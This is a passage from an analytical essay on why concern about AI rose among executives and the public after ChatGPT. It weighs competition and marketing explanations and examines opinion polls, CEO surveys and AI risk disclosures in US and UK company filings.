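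Investment by rivals has a similar effect. Once Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI and added its technology to Bing, Google had to respond. Hinton thought this made a halt very unlikely. In a capitalist system, he told a conference, "you can't stop Google [from] competing with Microsoft" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). Companies that only buy AI face a milder form of the same pressure. The historian David Noble found that managers automated factories in the 1970s and 1980s largely because they feared being left behind, whether or not the machines proved useful.

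The competition view therefore predicts that each industry will become concerned when its own customers or rivals turn to AI, with education and publishing early and businesses that sell physical goods later. The capability view predicts much the same order, but only the competition view predicts concern where competitors spend heavily on tools that do not yet work well. The competition view also predicts that leaders will mostly name competitive risks, with legal ones following as they hurry products out. The prominence of these two kinds of risk in company filings fits this view better than the other explanations.

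But competition alone doesn't explain why leaders began to worry. Amazon and Google were already competing in AI in 2017, when their leaders sounded cheerful about it. Students left Chegg because a free product was suddenly good enough and easy to use, so that competitive threat depended on both the model's capability and its interface. The view also explains why AI took up leaders' time better than it explains why they came to see it as dangerous to anyone outside the company.

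### Were the warnings a form of marketing?

The technology columnist Brian Merchant made the best-known case that the warnings were marketing, nine days after the pause letter. In the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI* (2023), he asked why the head of a company would keep saying on stage that his own product worried him. He answered that "apocalyptic doomsaying" sells. It makes ordinary users curious. More importantly, it persuades large companies, where Merchant expected OpenAI to make most of its money, that they must buy AI to survive a coming upheaval. Frightening talk does not put customers off when they are paying for power. Merchant did worry about bias, misinformation and the devalued work of artists and copywriters, and he thought talk of an all-powerful machine obscured these problems.

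Other critics have since repeated the charge. Quanta Magazine (2026) examined an alarming anecdote from GPT-4's system card, the document in which OpenAI described the model's tests and failures. OpenAI had left out the prompts and human interventions behind the story, and the magazine suggested that such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy." The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argued in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (2026) that fear of lost jobs had by then replaced fear of extinction as the sales pitch. Even Altman dismissed Amodei's warnings about employment as "fear-based marketing," according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026).

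If Merchant is right, warnings and competition were partly the same cause. An executive who heard that AI could overturn civilization may have concluded that his company should sign a contract before its rivals did.

Altman warned about AI in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent the idea to sell a chatbot. Many signers of the pause letter had no AI product, and a pause would have hurt the companies that did. (Musk is an exception, since he was soon reported to be backing a rival chatbot.) Concern is also common among specialists generally. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

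Some people who gave warnings also made sacrifices to do so. Hinton gave up his post at Google, though he was 75 and said that his age was part of the reason. Coxon's sacrifice is easier to measure, because he told Axios that he had resigned two months before any of his shares vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). That left him nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but his warning was aimed at OpenAI as well. These sacrifices are strong evidence that Hinton and Coxon were sincere, but much weaker evidence that companies were, since companies made similar statements without giving up anything comparable.

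*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler account of why hype and existential warnings grew together: ChatGPT brought in investment, and faster development then made people more worried. The paper also mentions that OpenAI used agreements to restrict discussion of all kinds of harm, which would be a strange policy for a company that wanted people to talk about doom. Hoes and Gilardi tested Merchant's point about distraction in an experiment summarized in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). People who read accounts of existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. Governments and funders might still be distracted.

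The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Dear AI Companies* that if the laboratories believe their products may cause a catastrophe, they should stop at once, and if they do not believe it, they are frightening millions of people for money. But a laboratory head can sincerely think that AI is dangerous and that a less careful rival would build it anyway. Newport finds this absurd, and compares it to Ford announcing that its trucks may burst into flames but that it must keep making them because other carmakers are less cautious. The belief is convenient for someone who wants to run an AI company, but people can hold convenient beliefs honestly. A sincere warning can also be good for sales, so evidence of sincerity does not settle whether the warnings helped to sell AI to frightened executives.

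### Telling the causes apart

ChatGPT's launch, GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the fall in Chegg's shares all came in the roughly eight months between Gates's private demonstration in September 2022 and the extinction statement. The causes also combined in individual people's thinking. Bengio had read Stuart Russell's book on the dangers of superhuman AI before its publication in 2019. He understood the argument and carried on as before. When ChatGPT came out he looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then showed better reasoning. Bengio says in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that his estimate of the time to human-level AI fell from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, and that he decided to sign the pause letter. ChatGPT and GPT-4 therefore helped produce one of the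 warnings that executives later heard. The letter cites the GPT-4 report and describes an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, so the warning was partly about capability and competition.

Company records are too coarse to separate the effects of capability, expert warnings and competition. In *Whose Risks Count*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tracked when 328 companies involved in AI incidents first disclosed each type of AI risk. Of these first disclosures, 94 percent came in 2023 or later, with many types of risk appearing at around the same time, and 27 percent came in the first quarter of 2024 alone. If companies had been copying early disclosers, each type should have spread gradually from the first company to name it. Allmendinger and colleagues read the pattern as a response to a shared shock after ChatGPT, though they could not rule out that companies were learning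 from incidents at their peers. By early 2024 that shock included GPT-4, the expert warnings and a year of heavy investment.

Better evidence would come from groups that met some of the causes and not others.

| Comparison | Interface view | Capability view | Warnings view | Competition view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early chatbot users and similar leaders who did not use one | Users worry more | Users of the strongest models worry most | Little difference | Little difference within an industry |
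| Countries with later access | Concern waits for access | Concern waits for a strong model | Concern follows the warnings | Concern follows local rivals |
| Firms with little AI use and no AI rivals | Concern if leaders try it themselves | Little concern | Concern as high as elsewhere | Little concern |
| Statements from December 2022 to early March 2023 | Concern already rising | Little rise yet | Little rise yet | A rise only where customers or rivals had moved |

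The most obvious way to test whether using AI makes people worry is to compare users with non-users, but this can easily mislead because people who try a new tool early differ from people who don't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts a typical manager, who uses AI for searches and emails and doesn't understand the hype, with an Anthropic employee who works with it all day and is sometimes frightened by it. Heavy use and stronger models might explain the employee's fear, but so might working with colleagues who talk about catastrophe in their spare time. A fair test would compare similar leaders, some of whom couldn't use AI at work for reasons outside their control, such as an employer's ban. Even then, those leaders could try it at home.

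Comparing countries comes closer to a natural experiment. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy after an order from the data-protection authority. The withdrawal lasted most of April 2023, just after the pause letter, but Italians had already had four months to try the chatbot. China is a more promising case because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there, and Baidu, the Chinese search company, did not open its own chatbot to the general public until the end of August 2023, three months after the extinction statement. Chinese companies listed in New York file annual reports with the SEC, so a researcher could check whether their warnings about AI came later than those of similar American firms, though Chinese politics and regulation would make the result harder to interpret.

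Firms that used little AI offer the clearest test of whether expert warnings caused the worry. A quarry operator with no AI products and no AI rivals, for example, had little reason to worry in 2023 apart from respected people's warnings that everyone should. Such firms would be easiest to find in the first half of that year, before software suppliers began adding AI to products that almost every business already used.

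## What surveys of the public and of chief executives show

Opinion polls give a rough check on when concern about AI rose and among whom. Few are useful for this, because most measure attitudes only once, and Our World in Data calls long-run comparable data on attitudes to AI rare. The most useful American series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked the public nearly the same question six times since 2021. It measures the public's feelings, not executives', but chief executives follow the same news and must answer to customers and employees who hold these views.

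### A jump in 2023, then a level line

The question, as it appears in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), is whether the growing use of AI in everyday life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The table's age breakdown comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). All figures are percentages. Every column except the last gives the share who were more concerned than excited.

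| Survey dates | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ | More excited than concerned, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1–7, 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 18 |
| Dec 12–18, 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 15 |
| Jul 31–Aug 6, 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 10 |
| Aug 12–18, 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 11 |
| Jun 9–15, 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 10 |
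| Jun 22–28, 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 9 |

The June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The earlier samples were larger, at roughly 5,000 to 11,000 adults. If two surveys are as precise as the latest one, a difference of more than about 2.5 points between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in 2023 was well above that threshold, but the small changes in the total since then have been below it. The margins of error are wider for individual age groups. The 2021 question described AI at more length, as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, but Pew Research Center had dropped that wording by December 2022, so the change cannot explain the 2023 rise.

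Pew's December 2022 survey began 12 days after ChatGPT's launch, and concern about AI had barely changed. This counts against the claim that ChatGPT alarmed people as soon as it appeared, though few people can have tried it by then. The entire 14-point rise came over the next seven months or so, a period that also included GPT-4's release and the expert warnings. Pew did not ask the question again during those months, so its surveys cannot show when in that period concern rose.

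People's own use of ChatGPT probably explains only part of the 14-point rise in concern. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), only 18 percent of adults had ever used ChatGPT in 2023. If 38 percent of these users were already concerned, the same share as among other adults, then the remaining 62 percent, or about 11 percent of all adults, could have become concerned. Even if all of them did, the total would have risen by only 11 points. If a third or half of them did, which is more realistic, most of the rise came from people who had never used ChatGPT. Some of those people may have used another chatbot, and many more had presumably seen other people's conversations in the news.

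The increases in concern by age also fit a cause that reached all ages about equally, such as news coverage, better than they fit direct use of chatbots. Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30, 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and 16 in each of the two older groups. If direct use had been the main cause, concern should have risen most among the young, because older people use chatbots much less. Even in 2026, 28 percent of those aged 50 and over reported using ChatGPT, compared with 57 percent of younger adults.

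Most of the people who moved into the concerned group probably had mixed feelings beforehand. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46 to 36 percent, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 15 to 10.

The share of adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026, though the 2026 question was worded slightly differently. Total concern did not change over the same years. The interface view therefore does not fit either period well, because concern jumped when few people had used a chatbot and then stopped rising while tens of millions more tried one.

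### Movements that cancel out

Overall concern has stayed level since 2023 partly because opposite changes in two age groups happened to offset each other. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64, while the other two age groups changed little. Those aged 50 to 64 mostly went back to mixed feelings, because the share who were more excited than concerned was 7 percent in 2023 and 8 percent in 2026.

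The later rise in concern among young adults needs a separate explanation, and fear for jobs is an obvious possibility. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. Most under-30s use chatbots, but they are as likely to think chatbots hurt their creativity as help it. Fear for jobs cannot fully explain the rise in concern, however, because the share of people aged 50 to 64 who expect job losses also rose, from 69 to 72 percent, while general concern in that group fell.

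Worry was less steady in a second repeated survey. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. The two surveys' questions differ, since someone can feel uneasy about AI in daily life and still think its harms and benefits balance. Their results for young adults are similar. In Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026.

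Neither question measures salience, or how readily a subject comes to mind. A person who chooses "more concerned than excited" when a pollster raises AI may not have thought about it for weeks. The surveys therefore show that people have remained willing to express concern for three years, but they are less direct evidence that people kept paying attention.

Americans also divided along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42 percent of liberals had this worry in 2023 and 61 percent had it in September 2026. Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals at first, at 45 percent, but their figure barely changed, to 44 percent.

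Republicans became more confident in the US government's ability to regulate AI, while Democrats became less confident. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center. By February 2026 the figures were 61 and 74 percent, counting independents with the party they lean toward. The presidency had meanwhile passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and many respondents were probably judging the administration more than the technology. But the parties' views of AI companies also diverged. In 2024, about six in ten in each party lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. Two years later, 53 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of Democrats did.

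This split matters for forecasts about company leaders because a chief executive takes a bigger risk by speaking about an issue associated with one party than about one that worries everybody. The split is American, and opinion elsewhere is mixed in a different way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, while anxiety also rose.

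### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in September 2026, after a summer of widely reported incidents involving AI agents. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The survey ran from September 24 to 28 and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In it, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast," 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow" (Associated Press, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

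Throughout 2026, a clear majority thought AI was moving too fast, but these polls don't show whether that majority grew or shrank. In May, 71 percent told YouGov (2026) that AI development was moving too fast. In February, 63 percent had told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, but Pew let people answer "not sure," and 16 percent did. Without them, its figure would be 75 percent. The differences in wording and answer options are big enough to account for most of the gaps between the polls, and Labow gives no earlier result for the AP-NORC question.

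The gap between the parties was wider in the later poll. In May, 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. In September, the AP-NORC figures were 76 and 54 percent. These figures again come from different pollsters, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a large gap that month. In that poll, conducted September 18 to 21, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

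Most of these questions don't show what people are worried about, but Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more specific. In its September survey, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Fear of losing control of AI is therefore widespread when pollsters ask about it, but misuse by people worries more Americans.

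In the same survey, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, about the same share as in March. If the summer's incidents had strongly affected how people felt about AI in general, that figure should have risen. But people can become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily lives.

Quinnipiac found that 47 percent favored slowing the development of powerful AI and 30 percent favored stopping it until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it.

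### Do people who use AI worry more?

If using a chatbot makes people take AI risk seriously, users should be more worried than non-users. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, allows a direct comparison. The center surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points for the full sample. Non-users had not used AI in the past month, light users had used it up to "a few times," and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day. The table gives the percentage of each group that expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

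| Effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US as a whole | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| Employment and jobs | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Privacy and data security | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| Children's safety online | 66 | 63 | 55 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57 | 50 | 49 |
| Education and skills | 49 | 42 | 31 |

Heavy users were much less gloomy about the country as a whole, the opposite of what a simple version of the interface view predicts. But they were just as pessimistic as everyone else about jobs and privacy. Perhaps they saw the same dangers but more benefits. In the center's spring survey, 72 percent of heavy users expected AI to help medical research, compared with 31 percent of non-users.

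The comparison is weak evidence about cause, because people who dislike AI have a good reason to avoid it. The gap between light users and non-users is also unstable. In February and March the two groups were level, with 47 and 46 percent expecting a negative effect on the country. By the summer, light users had become less negative and non-users more negative. But over the same period, non-users had grown from 16 to 21 percent of the public. If some disenchanted light users stopped using AI and became non-users, the gap would have opened without anyone changing their mind. The summer sample included only 253 non-users, so their figures could also be off by about 8 points.

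Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both surveys. A better test would compare those who started using AI between the surveys with those who did not, but the published report gives only average changes for everyone.

Over longer periods, use and worry have sometimes risen together. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64 percent in 2024, and that negative views had become more common over the past year in every age group. Adults under 50 use ChatGPT most, and the youngest of them have had the largest shift toward negative views of AI since 2023. But young adults are also the people looking for first jobs, which could explain their views whether or not they use chatbots.

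An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving a chatbot to a random selection of non-users, then asking both them and the remaining non-users about AI risk some weeks later. The Hoes and Gilardi experiment and the survey at the Harvard talk already suggest that warnings can increase worry without a demonstration, at least for a short time. That helps explain how concern could rise in 2023 among people who had never used ChatGPT.

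### The Yale poll of June 2023

Chief executives are much harder to survey than the public, since there are few of them and they seldom answer questionnaires. The best-known figure comes from a poll at an online summit that the Yale management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld held in June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement. Egan reported for CNN, in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, that 119 chief executives took part, including the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. Of these, 34 percent said AI could destroy humanity in ten years and 8 percent said five. The remaining 58 percent said it could never happen and that they were "not worried."

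The 42 percent figure therefore represents about 50 people, and the survey offered an odd set of answers. An executive who thought the danger was real but 30 years away had no answer that clearly fit, and neither did one who thought it possible but was not worried. The word "potentially" also meant that someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could truthfully be counted in the 42 percent.

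Reports of the answers to a second question conflict. According to Egan, 58 percent said the potential catastrophe of AI was not overstated and 42 percent said it was. But Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reports that 42 percent said AI could have catastrophic implications and 58 percent said it could not. If Egan's version is right, at least 16 percent of the group said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that talk of catastrophe was not overstated. They may have had some lesser catastrophe in mind, or one of the two outlets may have reversed the percentages.

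The same executives were enthusiastic about AI. Only 13 percent thought the opportunity was overstated. One after another described how their companies were already using it, and Walmart's Doug McMillon called it "really an exciting time." Sonnenfeld told CNN that the results on humanity's survival were "pretty dark and alarming." About a week later, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023) complained of "paralyzing societal alarmism" and wrote about the practical uses executives had described.

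The 119 respondents were not a random sample, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 9 points, does not apply. Fortune (2023) described the summit as invitation-only, so Sonnenfeld's institute decided who could attend, and the guests decided whether to come and whether to answer. Sonnenfeld and Tian put the number of chief executives present at 200, so perhaps four in ten did not vote. Those who did were spending the day discussing AI's opportunities and dangers, soon after prominent people in the field had warned of extinction.

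Such a sample can still show that a view exists. About 50 chief executives, in a group drawn from many industries, gave an answer that most chief executives would have found absurd in 2021. Fear of AI on that scale had evidently spread beyond philosophers and AI laboratories. But the poll doesn't show what share of all chief executives agreed. Nor does it show how long the respondents had held this fear, since nobody had asked the group before. A small panel would be more informative if the same people answered the same question every year, because the bias in who attends would then affect the trend less.

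### Later surveys of chief executives

Sonnenfeld's later summits dealt more with business than with survival. *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2024) describes a June 2024 meeting where executives talked about faster checkouts, travel recommendations and a robot that makes tortilla chips. The risks that speakers raised included attacks on AI models, the cost of complying with regulation, energy use and the difficulty of measuring returns. In June 2025, the institute polled more than 150 chief executives on whether hype had led to overinvestment in AI (Fortune, 2025). Sixty percent did not think so, and the other 40 percent were worried that a correction was coming, a financial concern that does not imply they thought AI was unsafe.

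Other surveys are no easier to compare with the 2023 poll. *Fortune/Deloitte CEO Survey* (Finzi, Molacek and Firth, 2025) had answers from only 69 chief executives, from 19 industries. Each person counts for about 1.4 percentage points, so ten people changing their minds would look like a substantial shift in opinion. The consulting firm BCG surveyed 640 chief executives, and the World Economic Forum (2026) summarized the results in January. Of those surveyed, 82 percent were more optimistic about AI than a year earlier, and only 6 percent of companies planned to cut back their investment if AI failed to produce results that year.

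*KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the most recent large survey, in which the accounting and consulting firm KPMG polled 400 chief executives of large US companies. Cybersecurity ranked first among the risks, and 85 percent expected cybercrime and cyber insecurity to affect their organization's prosperity over the next three years. AI was a large part of the reason. When giving reasons to spend more on security, 78 percent cited AI-powered social engineering (tricking employees into giving access) and targeted attacks, 76 percent cited AI-assisted malware or phishing, and 73 percent cited data and privacy risks from deploying AI agents.

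KPMG asked about harm to the company, so these answers do not show that chief executives had stopped fearing for humanity. They do show worry over specific ways that AI can hurt a business, and 48 percent of the executives planned to increase their spending on cybersecurity. A plan to spend money is better evidence of concern than a vote at an online event. However, KPMG has an interest in the finding. Its US chief executive, Tim Walsh, called securing old computer systems a "multi-billion dollar business opportunity" for the firm. He also advised trusting only the direction of the survey's staffing percentages, not the exact figures.

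Company leaders and the public differ so much in their views of AI that one group's mood is a poor guide to the other's. In June 2026, 9 percent of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI, while most of the chief executives BCG surveyed had grown more optimistic during the previous year. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports that executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI over their own judgment. Most Americans also expect AI to reduce employment. In KPMG's survey, 53 percent of chief executives were planning reductions in some areas because of AI, up from 35 percent a year earlier, although 89 percent still expected their total headcount to grow.

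## What company filings show

Surveys of chief executives are small, irregular and voluntary, while annual reports cover thousands of companies every year in roughly the same format. Mentions of AI risk in these reports rose far more steeply after 2022 than concern did in any poll, though it is less clear whose concern those mentions reflect.

Company filings may discuss AI risk because leaders came to fear AI, or because lawyers advised adding it to the list of risks and the chief executive signed a long document with a few new paragraphs in it. The text should differ depending on which explanation is right. If leaders' fears shape it, companies should name the risks that executives name in surveys, give details particular to their own business, and revise the text when something goes wrong. If lawyers shape it, the wording should be general and similar across companies, appear even at companies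 that make little use of AI, and concentrate on harms that could lead to lawsuits.

Lawyers' own accounts mostly support the view that risk factors reflect lawyers' caution more than leaders' worry. In National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025), practicing lawyers describe the drafting of risk factors as "inherently defensive and often influenced by peer bench-marking," though they think the choice of themes is still informative. Law firms also publish sample wording, such as the warning in Cooley's *The Most Common AI “Risk Factor” Categories* that new rules "may impose additional compliance burdens." Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote a 10-K in which Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies warned that the European Union's AI Act "may create additional compliance burdens." Blackstone may not have seen Cooley's list, since such phrases are common among lawyers,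 but a chief executive who was deeply worried about AI would probably have worded the warning differently.

### Thirty thousand American filings

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues at Maastricht University made the broadest count. They got their figures of 4 percent for 2020 and 43 percent for 2024 by searching more than 30,000 10-Ks for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot", "deepfake" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks). The search produced over 110,000 matches. The researchers checked 385 of these at random, and only two had nothing to do with AI. They did not measure how many passages the search missed, so the true shares may be slightly higher.

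Nearly all of the rise came after 2022. The 2024 share was seven times the 2022 share, which implies a 2022 share of about 6 percent. Companies mostly file their 10-Ks in the first three months after the calendar year ends, so the filings for 2022 appeared in early 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous but GPT-4 and the expert warnings were only just arriving. If ChatGPT alone alarmed company leaders, hardly any of that alarm appeared in these filings. Companies usually start from the previous year's text, which could explain part of the delay.

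Over the same years, the share of companies mentioning AI in the Business section, where they describe their main operations, rose from 12 percent to nearly 25 percent. By 2024, 26 percent of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in their Business section, while only 7 percent mentioned it in their Business section but not among their risks. About three in five of the companies that named AI as a risk did not mention it in their Business section.

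This fits the lawyer reading well, but there are two reasons for caution. AI can harm a company that doesn't use it, for example when a criminal uses it to imitate the finance director's voice. And a company that doesn't mention AI in its Business section may still use it. Banks were among the industries that seldom mentioned AI there, but many banks have long used machine learning to catch fraud, even though it isn't a product they sell.

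The 43 percent figure also depends on a low threshold, because any AI term in the risk factors was enough to count. The researchers read 495 of the sentences and discarded 51 that were headings or described no real risk, such as plain statements that the company used AI.

### Why other counts are higher

News reports more often cite the Conference Board, a business research group whose count covers only companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest US listed companies. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* found that 12 percent of these companies named AI as a material risk in 2023 and 72 percent did in 2025. *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025) gives the 2024 figure as 58 percent. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, released on April 22, 2026, raised the 2025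 figure to 83 percent.

Other organizations count different things. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* cites an Autonomy Institute review, which looked for companies that had added or expanded AI risk language since the year before. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) includes a count of companies that mention AI in their annual reports for any reason.

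| Source of the count | Companies | Filings | What counts | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | All that file 10-Ks, about 7,000 | For financial year 2024 | An AI term in the risk factors | 43 |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | Available by August 15, 2025 | AI as a material risk | 72 |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | Data as of December 2025 | AI as a risk | 83 |
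| Autonomy Institute, in Stanford Law School | S&P 500 | 10-Ks of 2025 | New or expanded AI risk language | 76 |
| The Motley Fool | S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 | Annual reports filed in 2026 | Any mention of AI | 85 |

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues label a filing by the year it covers, while the Conference Board appears to use the year in which the company filed it. The Maastricht figure for 2024 (43 percent) and the Conference Board's for 2025 (72 percent) therefore describe mostly the same season's filings. Company size probably explains most of the gap, because the Maastricht sample includes investment funds and thousands of small companies, many of which do not have to list risk factors at all. According to Vien, the Conference Board also defines AI broadly, including robotics and automation.

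The increase from 72 to 83 percent amounts to about 55 companies, and the Conference Board does not explain it. Companies whose financial years end in summer file in the autumn, so the December data would include some filings that the August data did not. The difference between the two figures is therefore not a reliable measure of how much concern grew in those four months.

All these counts are of companies that name AI as a risk, so they will soon be unable to rise much further. Once nearly every large company names it, the share will stay near its maximum whether leaders think about AI constantly or have forgotten it. After that, only the content of the disclosures can show whether their concern has changed.

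### Exaggerated claims and the regulator

Companies might have added AI risks because the SEC made them nervous. Its chair at the time, Gary Gensler, repeatedly warned companies against exaggerating their use of AI, or "AI-washing." In the first cases, on March 18, 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 (Fortune, 2024). Delphia had falsely claimed to use AI to predict which companies and trends were about to succeed, and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor." According to the consulting firm StoneTurn, the SEC moved on to public companies in January 2025 with a case against Presto Automation, which sold technology to restaurants.

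These cases came too late to have started the rise. The S&P 500 share had already risen from 12 to 58 percent in the 10-Ks of 2024, and most large companies file in February. The cases also concerned boasts about AI, and a company can avoid boasting without adding a risk factor. Still, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of an AI-washing case may explain why more companies mention AI as a risk than as part of their business. Shareholders have also sued companies for saying too little about the risks of their AI, which gives lawyers a good reason to recommend a paragraph on those risks.

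The SEC has not adopted a disclosure rule specific to AI. In December 2025 an advisory committee was considering whether to recommend that companies define AI, report how they use it and describe how their boards oversee it. Gensler's successor, Paul Atkins, rejected the idea and said existing rules already require companies to report material AI matters, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025).

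Companies in Europe face much more detailed rules on AI than American companies do. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) found a similar surge in disclosure of AI risk after 2023 among 350 large European companies. The Conference Board attributes the European rise largely to regulation, above all the AI Act, with its fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover. It attributes the American rise more to companies' growing dependence on AI and to expected scrutiny from investors. It tests neither explanation. Since disclosure reached similar levels under such different rules, regulation is unlikely to be the main cause in both places. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the AI Act also applies to many American companies that do business in Europe, and they often mention it in their 10-Ks.

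### Nearly ten thousand British reports

In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) tried to measure how much companies had to say about AI, beyond counting mentions. They collected 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK, where the law requires a company to describe its principal risks. A keyword search picked out 24,189 passages about AI. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labeled each passage according to whether the company was using AI, attributing a risk to it, naming a supplier or describing harm that had already happened. Mentioning AI near a risk was not enough for a passage to be labeled as a risk, so the threshold was higher than in the Maastricht study.

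The model also graded each risk passage. The lowest grade was boilerplate, which Jaworski and Sutton illustrate with "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business." A moderate passage identifies an area of risk, such as a warning that AI regulation may affect compliance, but does not describe how the harm would happen or what the company is doing about it. A substantive passage does both. In their example, a company has "allocated £5M to bring three high-risk AI systems into conformity" with the AI Act by the third quarter of 2025.

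The table gives the percentage of reports published each year that contained each kind of disclosure.

| Year published | Reports | AI in use | AI as a risk | Substantive on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,007 | 13.8 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 2021 | 1,328 | 20.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| 2022 | 1,853 | 22.5 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| 2023 | 1,905 | 25.8 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 1,828 | 36.8 | 30.4 | 3.3 |
| 2025 | 1,561 | 45.2 | 41.2 | 4.3 |

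Between 2020 and 2022, the share of reports describing AI in use rose by almost 9 percentage points, while the share naming it as a risk rose by only 2. Using more AI did not by itself lead companies to call it a risk. Risk mentions doubled in 2023, in reports that companies mostly drafted in the months after ChatGPT's launch, and then tripled in 2024. The American filings show the same delay, with the first big increase a full year after the launch.

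In 2025, 643 of the 1,561 reports named AI as a risk. The model rated 67 of these as substantive, which is 4.3 percent of all reports and about one in ten of those that named AI as a risk. It rated 78.5 percent of the 643 as moderate and only 11 percent as boilerplate. Typically, a company identified a particular danger but did not explain what it was doing about it.

The one-in-ten figure is also based on a strict standard. Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the grade that most of its risk passages received, with ties going to the higher grade. A report with one detailed paragraph about AI fraud and two vaguer ones about regulation would be graded moderate. The share of reports with at least one substantive passage is therefore at least 4.3 percent and may be much higher.

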